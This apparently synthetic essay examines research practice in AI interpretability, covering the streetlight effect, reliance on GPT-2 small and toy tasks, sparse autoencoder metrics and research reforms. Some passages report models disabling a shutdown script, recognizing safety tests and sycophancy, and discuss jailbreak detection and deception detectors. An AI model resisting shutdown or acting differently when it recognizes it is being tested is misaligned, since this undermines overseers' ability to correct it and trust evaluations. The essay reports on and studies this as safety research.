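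### How quickly errors are corrected

Interpretability researchers can correct published findings quickly, at least when a finding attracts attention. The card-shuffling dispute took 20 months from the first paper to the one that reconciled the two accounts, with about ten months between each paper and the next. Nainani and colleagues published their tests of the Mary-and-John circuit two years after the original paper. By comparison, Hill and Stein report that improved versions of rushed protein structures took 3.1 years on average to appear.

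Open code and models made it easier to re-examine published findings. Chughtai and colleagues released theirs, as did Wang and colleagues, so critics could start from the original setup. The critics also had help from the people they criticized. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for useful discussions, and Nanda for telling them "not [to] hold back for fear of offending [him]". Lan and colleagues compare this way of working to open-source software development.

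A larger community could speed up correction further, but the corrections described here do not show that it has. Stander and colleagues published before the workshop boom began, and both disputes concern unusually prominent papers on problems small enough to study exhaustively. The critics also had something new to publish, either a better explanation or an unexpected mechanism. A researcher who spends a month finding that an obscure circuit does not replicate has much less to publish.

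Many smaller corrections never become papers. Lan and colleagues note that failed reproductions, criticisms and partial results often appear only in forum comments, chat servers, social media threads or private messages, where they are easily lost. The group Second Look Research aims to produce open replications in a central place. Without such a resource, a newcomer who reads only the original paper may build on a result that others already know is wrong.

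## Which models and questions get studied because they are easy

The streetlight effect is named after an old joke about a man who drops his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. In research, it means that researchers choose what to study more by how easy it is to study than by how valuable they expect the results to be.

The effect is hard to recognize because ease legitimately raises a question's expected value. If an answer would be worth V, the chance of finding it is p and the work takes c months, the expected value per month is pV/c. In an invented example, explaining a circuit in a small model is worth 1, takes one month and has a 90% chance of success, while a method for detecting deception is worth 20, takes two months and has a 10% chance. The expected values per month are 0.9 and 1, so either choice is sensible. If the deception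 method were worth 100, its expected value per month would be 5, but a student who needs a publication this year might still choose the circuit because the deception project would still have a 90% chance of failing.

A large number of papers on easy subjects is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Stronger evidence would be that ease predicts attention even after accounting for importance, or that researchers keep neglecting a subject after it becomes practical to study. Research on human genes offers some evidence of both.

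### Why most human genes get little research

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers biologists had published about each human gene. Using 430 chemical, physical and biological features of 12,948 genes, they fitted a statistical model to 90% of the genes and predicted the number of papers about each of the rest. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

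| Information used | Rank correlation with number of papers |
|---|---|
| 15 most useful features | 0.61 |
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| All features and the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| All features and the number of papers on related genes in other species | 0.87 |

The 15 features included how much RNA and protein cells make from a gene, how long the gene is, whether its protein repels water, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily they could study a gene with traditional methods.

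The most-studied genes tend to be more important. Compared with the least-studied genes, they were three to five times as likely to be sensitive to mutations or to have been identified in genome-wide association studies, but they received 13 times as much attention. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health followed a similar pattern. The features and the research history of related genes predicted a gene's funding with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for its known links to disease. Using both raised the correlation only to 0.73.

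These comparisons are not conclusive. Stoeger and colleagues use intolerance of mutations both as a predictor and as a sign of importance, so some of the apparent effect of ease may be due to importance. A gene four times as likely to matter could also deserve 13 times the attention if a few genes matter enormously.

The better evidence is that biologists' choice of genes to study hardly changed when technology improved. The 16% of genes they had described by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. They had never devoted a full paper to another 27% of genes, although data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83% of these.

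Later work looked for the stage at which neglected genes drop out. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) reports that these genes are often hits in genome-wide experiments, but that researchers shift their focus to familiar genes when they summarize and write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that researchers studying the new disease had so far ignored genes that genome-wide data linked to it, unless those genes were already popular before the pandemic. A tool that searches everything evenly therefore does not prevent neglect if researchers then pursue only the results they recognize.

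### The models and tasks that interpretability papers use

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on how language models handle syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. Of the 3,074 results, 30% were for BERT itself and 58% were for BERT and its variants combined. Most of the papers (69%) tested only English.

Most of the studies in the review looked at formal properties, such as parts of speech or whether a verb agrees with its subject, which the review calls "relatively easy to get at with current NLP tools". Far fewer looked at how grammar interacts with meaning, as in negation or what a pronoun refers to. Models also tend to do worse on these less-studied topics. On one English test, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for the rules on what a pronoun can refer to.

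BERT's share probably overstates the streetlight effect, because BERT was a leading model when this research began to grow quickly and the number of papers peaked in 2022. Graichen and colleagues also report that researchers have recently begun to study a wider range of models. Their review includes studies that examine only a model's outputs and excludes blog posts, so its percentages don't describe mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

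GPT-2 small is the equivalent of BERT in mechanistic interpretability. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it alongside three newer models with 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 117 million, so the largest model is almost 70 times its size. *MIB* notes that researchers have studied GPT-2 small extensively but that it may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models trained on more data.

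The standard tasks are similarly simple. Besides the Mary-and-John circuit, *The Story is Not the Science* cites circuits for greater-than comparisons in GPT-2, gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, and Python documentation in a model with only four layers. Wang and colleagues complained as early as 2022 that most earlier work either studied simple behaviours in small models or described complicated ones in general terms.

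Researchers also have a methodological reason to choose tasks that models do well. According to *MIB*, a mechanistic analysis generally makes sense only if the model can perform the task. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a working mechanism, but it steers researchers away from studying the model's errors, which the people who rely on it would most like explained.

The gene study tried to measure importance separately from ease, but none of the evidence here does. Someone could run a similar analysis by predicting the number of papers on each model from its size, its release date and whether its weights are public, then checking how much the model's number of users improves the prediction.

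### Interpretability compared with other safety subjects

The automated count of conference papers suggests a similar concentration among safety subjects. Interpretability accounts for 657 papers, or 28% of the safety total. There are 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and nine on control, which covers methods meant to stop a model from doing harm even if it is working against its developers. Only five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw.

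However, acceptance at a machine-learning conference is a biased measure of effort. Reviewers expect experiments and measurable results, which interpretability researchers can easily supply. Policy researchers often publish elsewhere, and people who study biological weapons have good reasons to withhold details. The count also assigned each paper to a single subject, so a paper that used a probe to detect deception might appear only under interpretability.

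Correcting for these biases could shrink the gap between 657 and nine considerably, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it. They may also help cause the gap, because a student whose career depends on conference papers has a reason to pick a subject that conferences accept.

### The argument against toy problems

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability researchers were studying the wrong things. In his view, the field's purpose is to find faults in AI systems where mistakes would be dangerous, but researchers had consistently avoided such systems in favour of toy problems, such as how a network detects curves or does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). He complained that papers did not explain how researchers chose their tasks or why the tasks mattered for safety, so readers could not rule out that researchers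 had tried several and reported the one that worked. Wang and colleagues did say they chose their task because it looked solvable, but this rather supports his point that researchers favoured toy problems.

The argument depends most on the claim that success with toy problems won't carry over to serious ones. A person can guess that a network detects curves by combining edges, and then look for that mechanism. But people use neural networks for problems they don't know how to program, so they are unlikely to guess the mechanism behind a serious failure. Researchers who study only mechanisms they can guess avoid the hardest step, coming up with the hypothesis.

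Casper also objects to hand-picked examples. One influential article on image classifiers opened with striking pictures of what particular neurons respond to, but he found that pictures for typical neurons were much harder to describe. Researchers who judge a method by its best examples will improve its best case, but someone checking a system for faults needs a method that works on average or in the worst case. Choosing a few recognizable neurons out of thousands also resembles how biologists left unfamiliar genes out of their papers.

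Before Nainani and colleagues published their tests, Casper found a sentence that the Mary-and-John algorithm gets wrong. In it, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. GPT-2 small correctly chose Charlie as the recipient, but the algorithm would have chosen Alice, because hers is the only name that appears once.

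Some of his evidence is thin. To judge how well the wider field evaluated its methods, he looked at only four papers, the ones NeurIPS accepted in 2021 with "interpretability" in the title. He also accepts some work on toy problems and objects mainly that it takes up most of the effort. That makes his argument harder to test, because nobody knows what share would be right.

### Prestige and usefulness to AI companies

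*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a forum post from 2024, attributes the field's popularity to incentives. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget, and the post points out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. By analogy, AI companies have a reason to support interpretability because seeing inside a model could help them find inefficiencies and build better products. They can offer well-paid, prestigious jobs, training programmes prepare people for them, and newcomers copy whoever seems to be doing well. Researchers could then end up doing what suits the companies while believing they chose it to make AI safer.

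The weak point in the post's argument is its claim that interpretability helps companies much. Its main evidence is one design for faster language models that drew on interpretability benchmarks. One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, interpretability had not yet led to any major advance in AI capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. The same commenter thought the subject was popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while many questions more relevant to controlling very advanced AI are miserable to work on. By that explanation, the streetlight effect would occur even without commercial incentives.

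If people chose what to study by its usefulness to companies, they would concentrate on methods for improving large commercial models. If they chose by ease, they would write many papers about small public models and well-defined tasks, which is closer to what the evidence shows. Salaries and prestige could still affect who enters the field. The post's author later acknowledged other possible reasons that commenters had raised, including that interpretability trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs.

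### What easy cases are good for

Toy problems make it much easier to check whether an explanation is right. In the card-shuffling dispute, researchers could compare explanations rigorously because they could list every possible input. There is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it fails on a problem whose answer is known, though a method that succeeds on such a problem may still fail on a larger model.

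Basic research can also take a long time to become useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until cryptographers used it in modern encryption, and that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He therefore prefers to judge interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing the whole area. However, his examples are all successes, so they don't show how many obscure subjects never became useful.

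Potts also credits interpretability with improving AI. His examples are a leading image classifier from 2013 and newer language-model designs that build on the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These examples answer the charge that the field is useless, but they also strengthen the rocket analogy, because better models are what AI companies sell.

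Potts concedes much of the critics' case on safety. When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix it. Potts remains optimistic about the long run but wants researchers to analyse important problems as well as toy ones.

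The gene study also bears on the defence that Wang and colleagues borrowed from fruit fly biologists. Research on flies, yeast and mice led biologists to many human genes, but Stoeger and colleagues found that human genes with no known relatives in other species remained much less studied. Researchers could similarly learn a lot from GPT-2 small about mechanisms it shares with larger models, but little about behaviour that only larger models show, such as recognizing a safety test.

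### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts from a practical problem in making advanced AI safe and chooses a proxy task, a measurable version of that problem in today's models. The team tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve the model's internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that its instructions conflicted. Once they stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

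The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda's team notes that the direction could have contained something that caused bad behaviour, but doubts it did. This work is much closer to what Casper had asked for than another study of a circuit in GPT-2 small.

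The team also largely agrees with Casper about which models to study. It warns that work on toy models and GPT-2 small can easily describe "weird quirks that will not generalise", and it holds such projects to a higher standard. It suspects that curiosity-driven basic science gets too much effort because researchers enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on complete reverse engineering in particular.

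Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models and wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

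Gao deliberately chooses small models. He hopes that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits of about six neurons and attention channels that explain behaviours roughly as complex as the Mary-and-John task. The original circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. But the simpler circuits come from models trained specially to be interpretable, and Gao can only guess that the technique will extend to existing models.

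Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 workshop partly to encourage debate between the two camps. Many researchers belong to neither, and Barez and colleagues list four other orientations, including the study of how models change during training.

The pragmatic approach deals with the streetlight effect more directly, because researchers must say why a problem matters before they choose a task. But they still need a proxy task that works on today's models, and Nanda's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. This can leave important questions unstudied. For example, future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such reasoning extremely important, but finds it hard to study productively because nobody knows what those models will look like.

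A proxy task may also capture only the easy part of a problem. The team acknowledges that a lie detector could score very well yet miss strategic deception if it works only when a model openly states its plan to lie. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that judging research this way favours whatever improves the chosen metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Another critic, commenting on the team's post, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for.

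Ambitious researchers can pursue questions with no immediate use, but they depend on small models and are also tempted to do easy work. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Researchers don't want to spend months meeting a stricter standard only to produce a result that looks no more impressive than earlier papers. Gao wants the field to value rigour more, but that requires reviewers and employers to reward it.

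*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes combining the two approaches by training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while forcing the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. This could make much larger models practical to study. But the assistant needs many training examples with answers that researchers can check. Researchers have plenty of these for ordinary web text but few for a model that hides its aims.

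## When a field settles on a few metrics

Once many researchers use the same indirect score, a new method has to improve that score to look like progress. This works well if the score tracks what they want to know. The worry about metric convergence is that it may not, and that a field could then raise its scores for years without understanding its subject any better. Sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case in interpretability, because researchers spent more than a year improving two scores and then tested how useful the improvements were.

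### Reconstruction and sparsity

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic version of a sparse autoencoder. Given activations x, unit activities h and a reconstruction x̂, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|.

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum grows as more units become active, so minimizing it pushes most of them towards zero, and λ sets how strongly.

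This formula doesn't refer to concepts, so an autoencoder can score well without finding any. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited units could have one for every possible pattern of activations. It would reconstruct each pattern perfectly with a single active unit, but as a lookup table it would explain nothing.

To compare autoencoders, researchers usually plot reconstruction against the average number of active units. They often measure reconstruction by its effect on the model's error in predicting the next word:

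loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's normal error, H* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these are 3, 3.4 and 11, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss.

These scores became the standard mainly because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with. Researchers can calculate them automatically for any autoencoder, without labelled data. Most of the alternatives measured something narrower, and automated ratings of the units' interpretability often failed to distinguish between designs. Researchers released eight designs between October 2023 and December 2024. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the field developed most of the improvements by optimizing reconstruction at a given sparsity.

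### How a better score can hide a worse explanation

Suppose a model represents both the general fact that a word starts with S and the specific fact that the word is "short". The second never occurs without the first. The obvious solution is one unit for each fact, so that both are active on "short". But an autoencoder can also build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" unit and leave the general unit off:

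| Word | Active with separate units | Active after merging |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only |

The reconstruction is identical in both cases, but the merged version needs one active unit for "short" instead of two. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They prove that it lowers the training penalty whenever a specific feature always comes with a general one. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both are present, p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The expected sparsity penalty from the two units, before multiplying by λ, is

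p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

In their toy experiment, the general feature was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, so p₁₁ was 0.05 and p₁₀ was 0.20. Complete absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. It also means that the general unit misses a fifth of the cases it seems to detect. (The proof lets the merged unit's direction grow longer. If every direction must have length 1, the merged unit has to be about 1.41 times as active, but that is still less than two units with an activity of 1 each.)

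The same thing happens in real models. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small public model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a unit that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A different unit was active on "short". Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first unit's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, the unit no longer had a significant effect on whether the model could name the word's first letter.

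Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. Missing the word "short" is harmless, but a unit that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps, and someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most would not notice them.

### Whether the usual scores predicted anything else

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including absorption and how well single units match known concepts. When fewer than 100 units were active, the BatchTopK design reconstructed activations best. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, came fifth, but it scored best on five of the eight measures in the range of sparsity that researchers normally use. Someone who had compared only the standard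 reconstruction curves would probably have rejected it.

Enlarging the autoencoders from about 4,000 units to 65,000 also had mixed effects. It generally improved reconstruction and the automated interpretability ratings but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

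Matryoshka's result is less secure than it looked in 2025. Two of its five wins were on measures that a later audit, described below, found unreliable, and on one of those measures its advantage did not appear in a smaller model. The more general finding is more secure because it depends only on the rankings disagreeing.

### Practical tests against simple baselines

If autoencoders find a model's real concepts, they should help with some task people care about. Three groups tested this in early 2025 and compared autoencoders with simpler methods.

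Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. An ordinary probe reads the model's activations directly, while an autoencoder probe reads a few selected autoencoder units. To imitate a practitioner, the researchers chose the best of five ordinary methods on one set of examples and tested it on another, then repeated this with autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the option lowered average performance slightly. Adding autoencoder probes did not help on average when data was scarce or one answer was rare, and they did worse than ordinary probes when many labels were wrong.

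One unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did much worse in French because it wasn't active on the French translation at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset, using each unit's highest activity anywhere in a text rather than its activity at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last word. When they also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins came from a weak baseline. In a forum post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they found a stronger baseline.

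They also compared eight autoencoder designs in order of release. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvements in reconstruction had therefore produced no clear gain on this task.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users asking a model for something harmful. They trained probes on requests disguised with some kinds of jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on requests disguised with other kinds. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

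An ordinary linear probe scored over 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used a single autoencoder unit did much worse. Probes that used about 20 units fitted the original data well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, contrary to the team's expectations. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe's AUC fell by 0.048 when it was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

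Smith and colleagues don't claim to know why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even an ideal autoencoder might not beat a linear probe. They did find one good use for autoencoders, which was checking data. One of the units that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples turned out to include questions. An ordinary probe could have learned to use that difference without anyone noticing, although Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler tools to find similar flaws in datasets.

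Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether autoencoders could steer two Gemma models towards 500 concepts. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept scores 0. They also tested whether each method could detect the concepts in text. These are some of the results:

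| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

The difference-in-means method averages the activations for texts with the concept and, separately, for texts without it, then subtracts one average from the other. This simple method did better than the autoencoders on both tests.

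The autoencoders scored poorly on detection partly because of how their units were labelled. When the researchers chose a unit for each concept using labelled examples instead of automatically written descriptions, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The detection task also seems to have been fairly easy, since a program that only counts words scored 0.914.

These results are not fully independent, because some of the papers share authors. Neel Nanda was an author of both probing studies and of *SAEBench*, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who led the development of two of the eight designs, worked on both probing studies. To their credit, they published evidence against a method they had helped build. *AxBench* came from a separate group at Stanford, so its agreement with the other results is more informative.

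### Where sparse autoencoders stood in 2026

After these tests, Smith's team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring strange behaviour in models. It advised other researchers to spend much less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on finding and fixing specific flaws such as absorption.

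In December 2025, Nanda noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had also beaten more complex methods in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet recognizing when it is being tested.

The case against autoencoders weakened somewhat in May 2026. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that *AxBench* had underestimated autoencoders because the units it used were poorly labelled. They matched units to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each unit. With these changes, autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark, though they still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

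However, they filtered out units that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept at most the 50 best matches between units and tags, so their result shows that some units steer well but not that a typical one does. The method also needs labelled data, whereas much of the appeal of autoencoders was that they might reveal concepts nobody had thought to label.

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random autoencoders score almost as well as fully trained ones. The standard measures are still in use despite such criticism. *Mind the Tail* (October 2026), a paper on selecting training data, chose its main autoencoder for its balance of sparsity, reconstruction and how well it preserved the original model's representations and predictions. That is a reasonable way to choose a tool for a particular job, and one paper can't show what most researchers do.

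### The same problem with circuits

Researchers who look for circuits also use two metrics, faithfulness and size. Neither is enough alone; the whole model, for example, is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself. A good circuit should reproduce the behaviour with few components, much as a good autoencoder should reconstruct activations with few units.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what the researcher substitutes for the activations outside the circuit. In a hypothetical example, a model prefers the right name by 4 points. The circuit contributes 3 points, and other heads contribute 1 point whatever names the sentence contains. If the researcher replaces those heads' outputs with their averages, the extra point remains and the circuit scores 4 out of 4, or 100%. If the researcher replaces the outputs with zeros, the extra point disappears and the circuit scores 3 out of 4, or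 75%.

Averages are suitable for testing whether the circuit explains what varies between sentences, and zeros for testing whether it works without any outside help. But the paper may report only one percentage. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that faithfulness scores change with small choices like this one, so a circuit that scores 90% in one paper is not necessarily better than one that scores 87% in another.

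This matters more when researchers use faithfulness both to find and to judge circuits. An automated search will select components that score well under the chosen replacement, so a test that uses the same replacement will confirm the selection. A higher score is also not always better, as the Mary-and-John circuit's scores above 100% showed.

Lan and colleagues describe another requirement, minimality, which means that removing any component should make the circuit match the model less well. This prevents researchers from padding a circuit with unnecessary parts to raise its faithfulness. But it can also penalize correct circuits, because a component with a backup may seem unnecessary even though the model uses it.

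### An earlier case in machine learning

As in interpretability, reported progress in metric learning has turned out to be smaller than it looked. Researchers in this field train networks to place similar things, such as two photographs of the same bird species, close together ("metric" here means a measure of distance). Musgrave and colleagues (2020) compared methods from several years of papers under the same conditions and found that most of the reported gains vanished.

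Newer metric-learning methods were mostly no better than older ones even on the field's own scores, while newer sparse autoencoders did reconstruct activations better, but this did not reliably help with anything else. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a review by Liao and colleagues that draws the same distinction. The review, based on 107 surveys of evaluation failures in machine learning, separates problems within a test, such as noise and weak baselines, from a failure of progress to carry over to other tasks. Comparing methods under equal conditions addresses the problems within a test, but researchers can find out whether progress carries over only by trying other tasks.

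Autoencoder research had both problems. The apparent advantage of pooling came largely from a weak baseline, and the gains in reconstruction did not carry over.

### What shared metrics are good for

Without shared tests, the doubts about autoencoders might have remained a matter of opinion. *AxBench* compared prompting, retraining and autoencoders on the same scale, and anyone who disagreed could run the same benchmark with better labels, as Jørgensen and Hansen did. Kantamneni and colleagues could compare designs under similar conditions because they used autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. A new version of the probing test in *SAEBench* then included the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original had used only five.

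Chanin audited six of the *SAEBench* measures and found this new version the most reliable. The measures can therefore improve when researchers share and criticize them.

The audit found serious faults in two other metrics. For spurious correlation removal, researchers start with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one whose training examples of doctors were all men. They delete the units most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. For targeted probe perturbation, they delete the units associated with one category and check whether only that category's probe gets worse. When researchers deleted 500 units, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse.

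Noise was another problem. With 50 units deleted, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, but the scores of two autoencoders tested once each would need to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be considered reliable. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, using three random seeds for each. On several measures, a different autoencoder scored best with each seed, so if a researcher trained each version once and published the best score, that result would mostly be due to chance.

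### Benchmarks with known answers

Chanin could test whether the measures track quality because he used artificial activations whose true features he knew. The activations came from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which he helped create. It contains 16,384 features, some more common than others and some arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 autoencoders on the activations and built a perfect one from the true features. The perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal, even at the standard setting. Scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true features.

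Probing did much better, with a correlation of 0.82 on one set of tasks, but it was less useful for telling good autoencoders apart. On the simplest tasks, nearly all scored above 0.99, even though their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

InterpBench applies the same idea to circuits. It contains networks trained to carry out a chosen algorithm, so researchers know which circuit a method should find. MIB doesn't provide known answers, but it tests different methods on the same models and tasks so that their results can be compared. Both let researchers reject a method that fails where a good one should succeed, which they can't do with a faithfulness score from a single paper.

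Benchmarks with known answers are less realistic. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network learned, but a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may be organized quite differently from an ordinary language model. A method that works well on tidy, artificial circuits may therefore fail on messy ones. *SynthSAEBench* also builds its activations by adding together a few active features, as sparse autoencoders assume real models do. If real models also store information in other ways, the benchmark won't show what autoencoders miss.

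The results of an artificial test also depend on its details. When Chanin varied the synthetic model within reasonable limits, the correlation between spurious correlation removal scores and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Someone who had built only the most favourable version would have endorsed the measure. Chanin acknowledges that even the measures that passed his checks could be inaccurate for real language models.

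Results from ordinary models, such as those *MIB* uses, avoid this problem, but a high score can still reflect the wrong property. For example, if the patching directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined had been ranked by size of effect, the most inflated one would have come first.

Researchers can also raise a score without meaning to cheat. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme autoencoder in which most units respond to specific pairs of words, while a small group does all the reconstruction. If it had 100,000 units, and 2,000 of them were always active and uninterpretable, it would be 98% interpretable when averaged over units. But most of the units active on any particular sentence would be from the other 2%. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each unit's rating by how often the unit is active, which would give this autoencoder a very low score.

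## Reforms that raise research quality and their use in interpretability

Better benchmarks don't stop researchers from reporting only their best result or give them a reason to repeat old experiments. Other sciences have tried to solve these problems by changing how they publish, fund and review research. The evidence for most of these reforms is weaker than their popularity suggests, because journals and funders rarely introduced them in a way that allows a fair comparison. Genetics, for example, adopted larger samples, a strict significance threshold and mandatory replication at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

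### Preregistration in heart trials

Preregistration is meant to reduce selective reporting. Researchers put their plan on record before a study, so readers can check whether the result a paper emphasizes is the one the researchers set out to test.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 later trials (8%). Researchers had publicly registered the main outcome of every later trial before publishing, but had not done so for any of the earlier ones.

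In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials would have looked successful, or about half, which is close to the rate before 2000.

This is still a before-and-after comparison, because the sample contains no registered trials from before 2000 and no unregistered ones from after. Anything else that changed around that time could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and that the institute had become more involved in running its trials. They could rule out some alternatives, such as a change in how often trials compared the treatment with a placebo, which was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%).

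A change in the kind of outcome measured doesn't explain the drop either. By a rough count from the published list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured an intermediate sign such as blood pressure or artery thickness, which is easier to improve than survival, compared with four of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 did afterwards. Registration is a plausible cause, though Kaplan and Irvin explicitly decline to call it one.

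### Registered reports in psychology

A registered report is a stricter version of preregistration. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can still add exploratory analyses later. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. The format should reduce selection by making it harder for authors to change their hypothesis and by preventing journals from rejecting papers for finding nothing.

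*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

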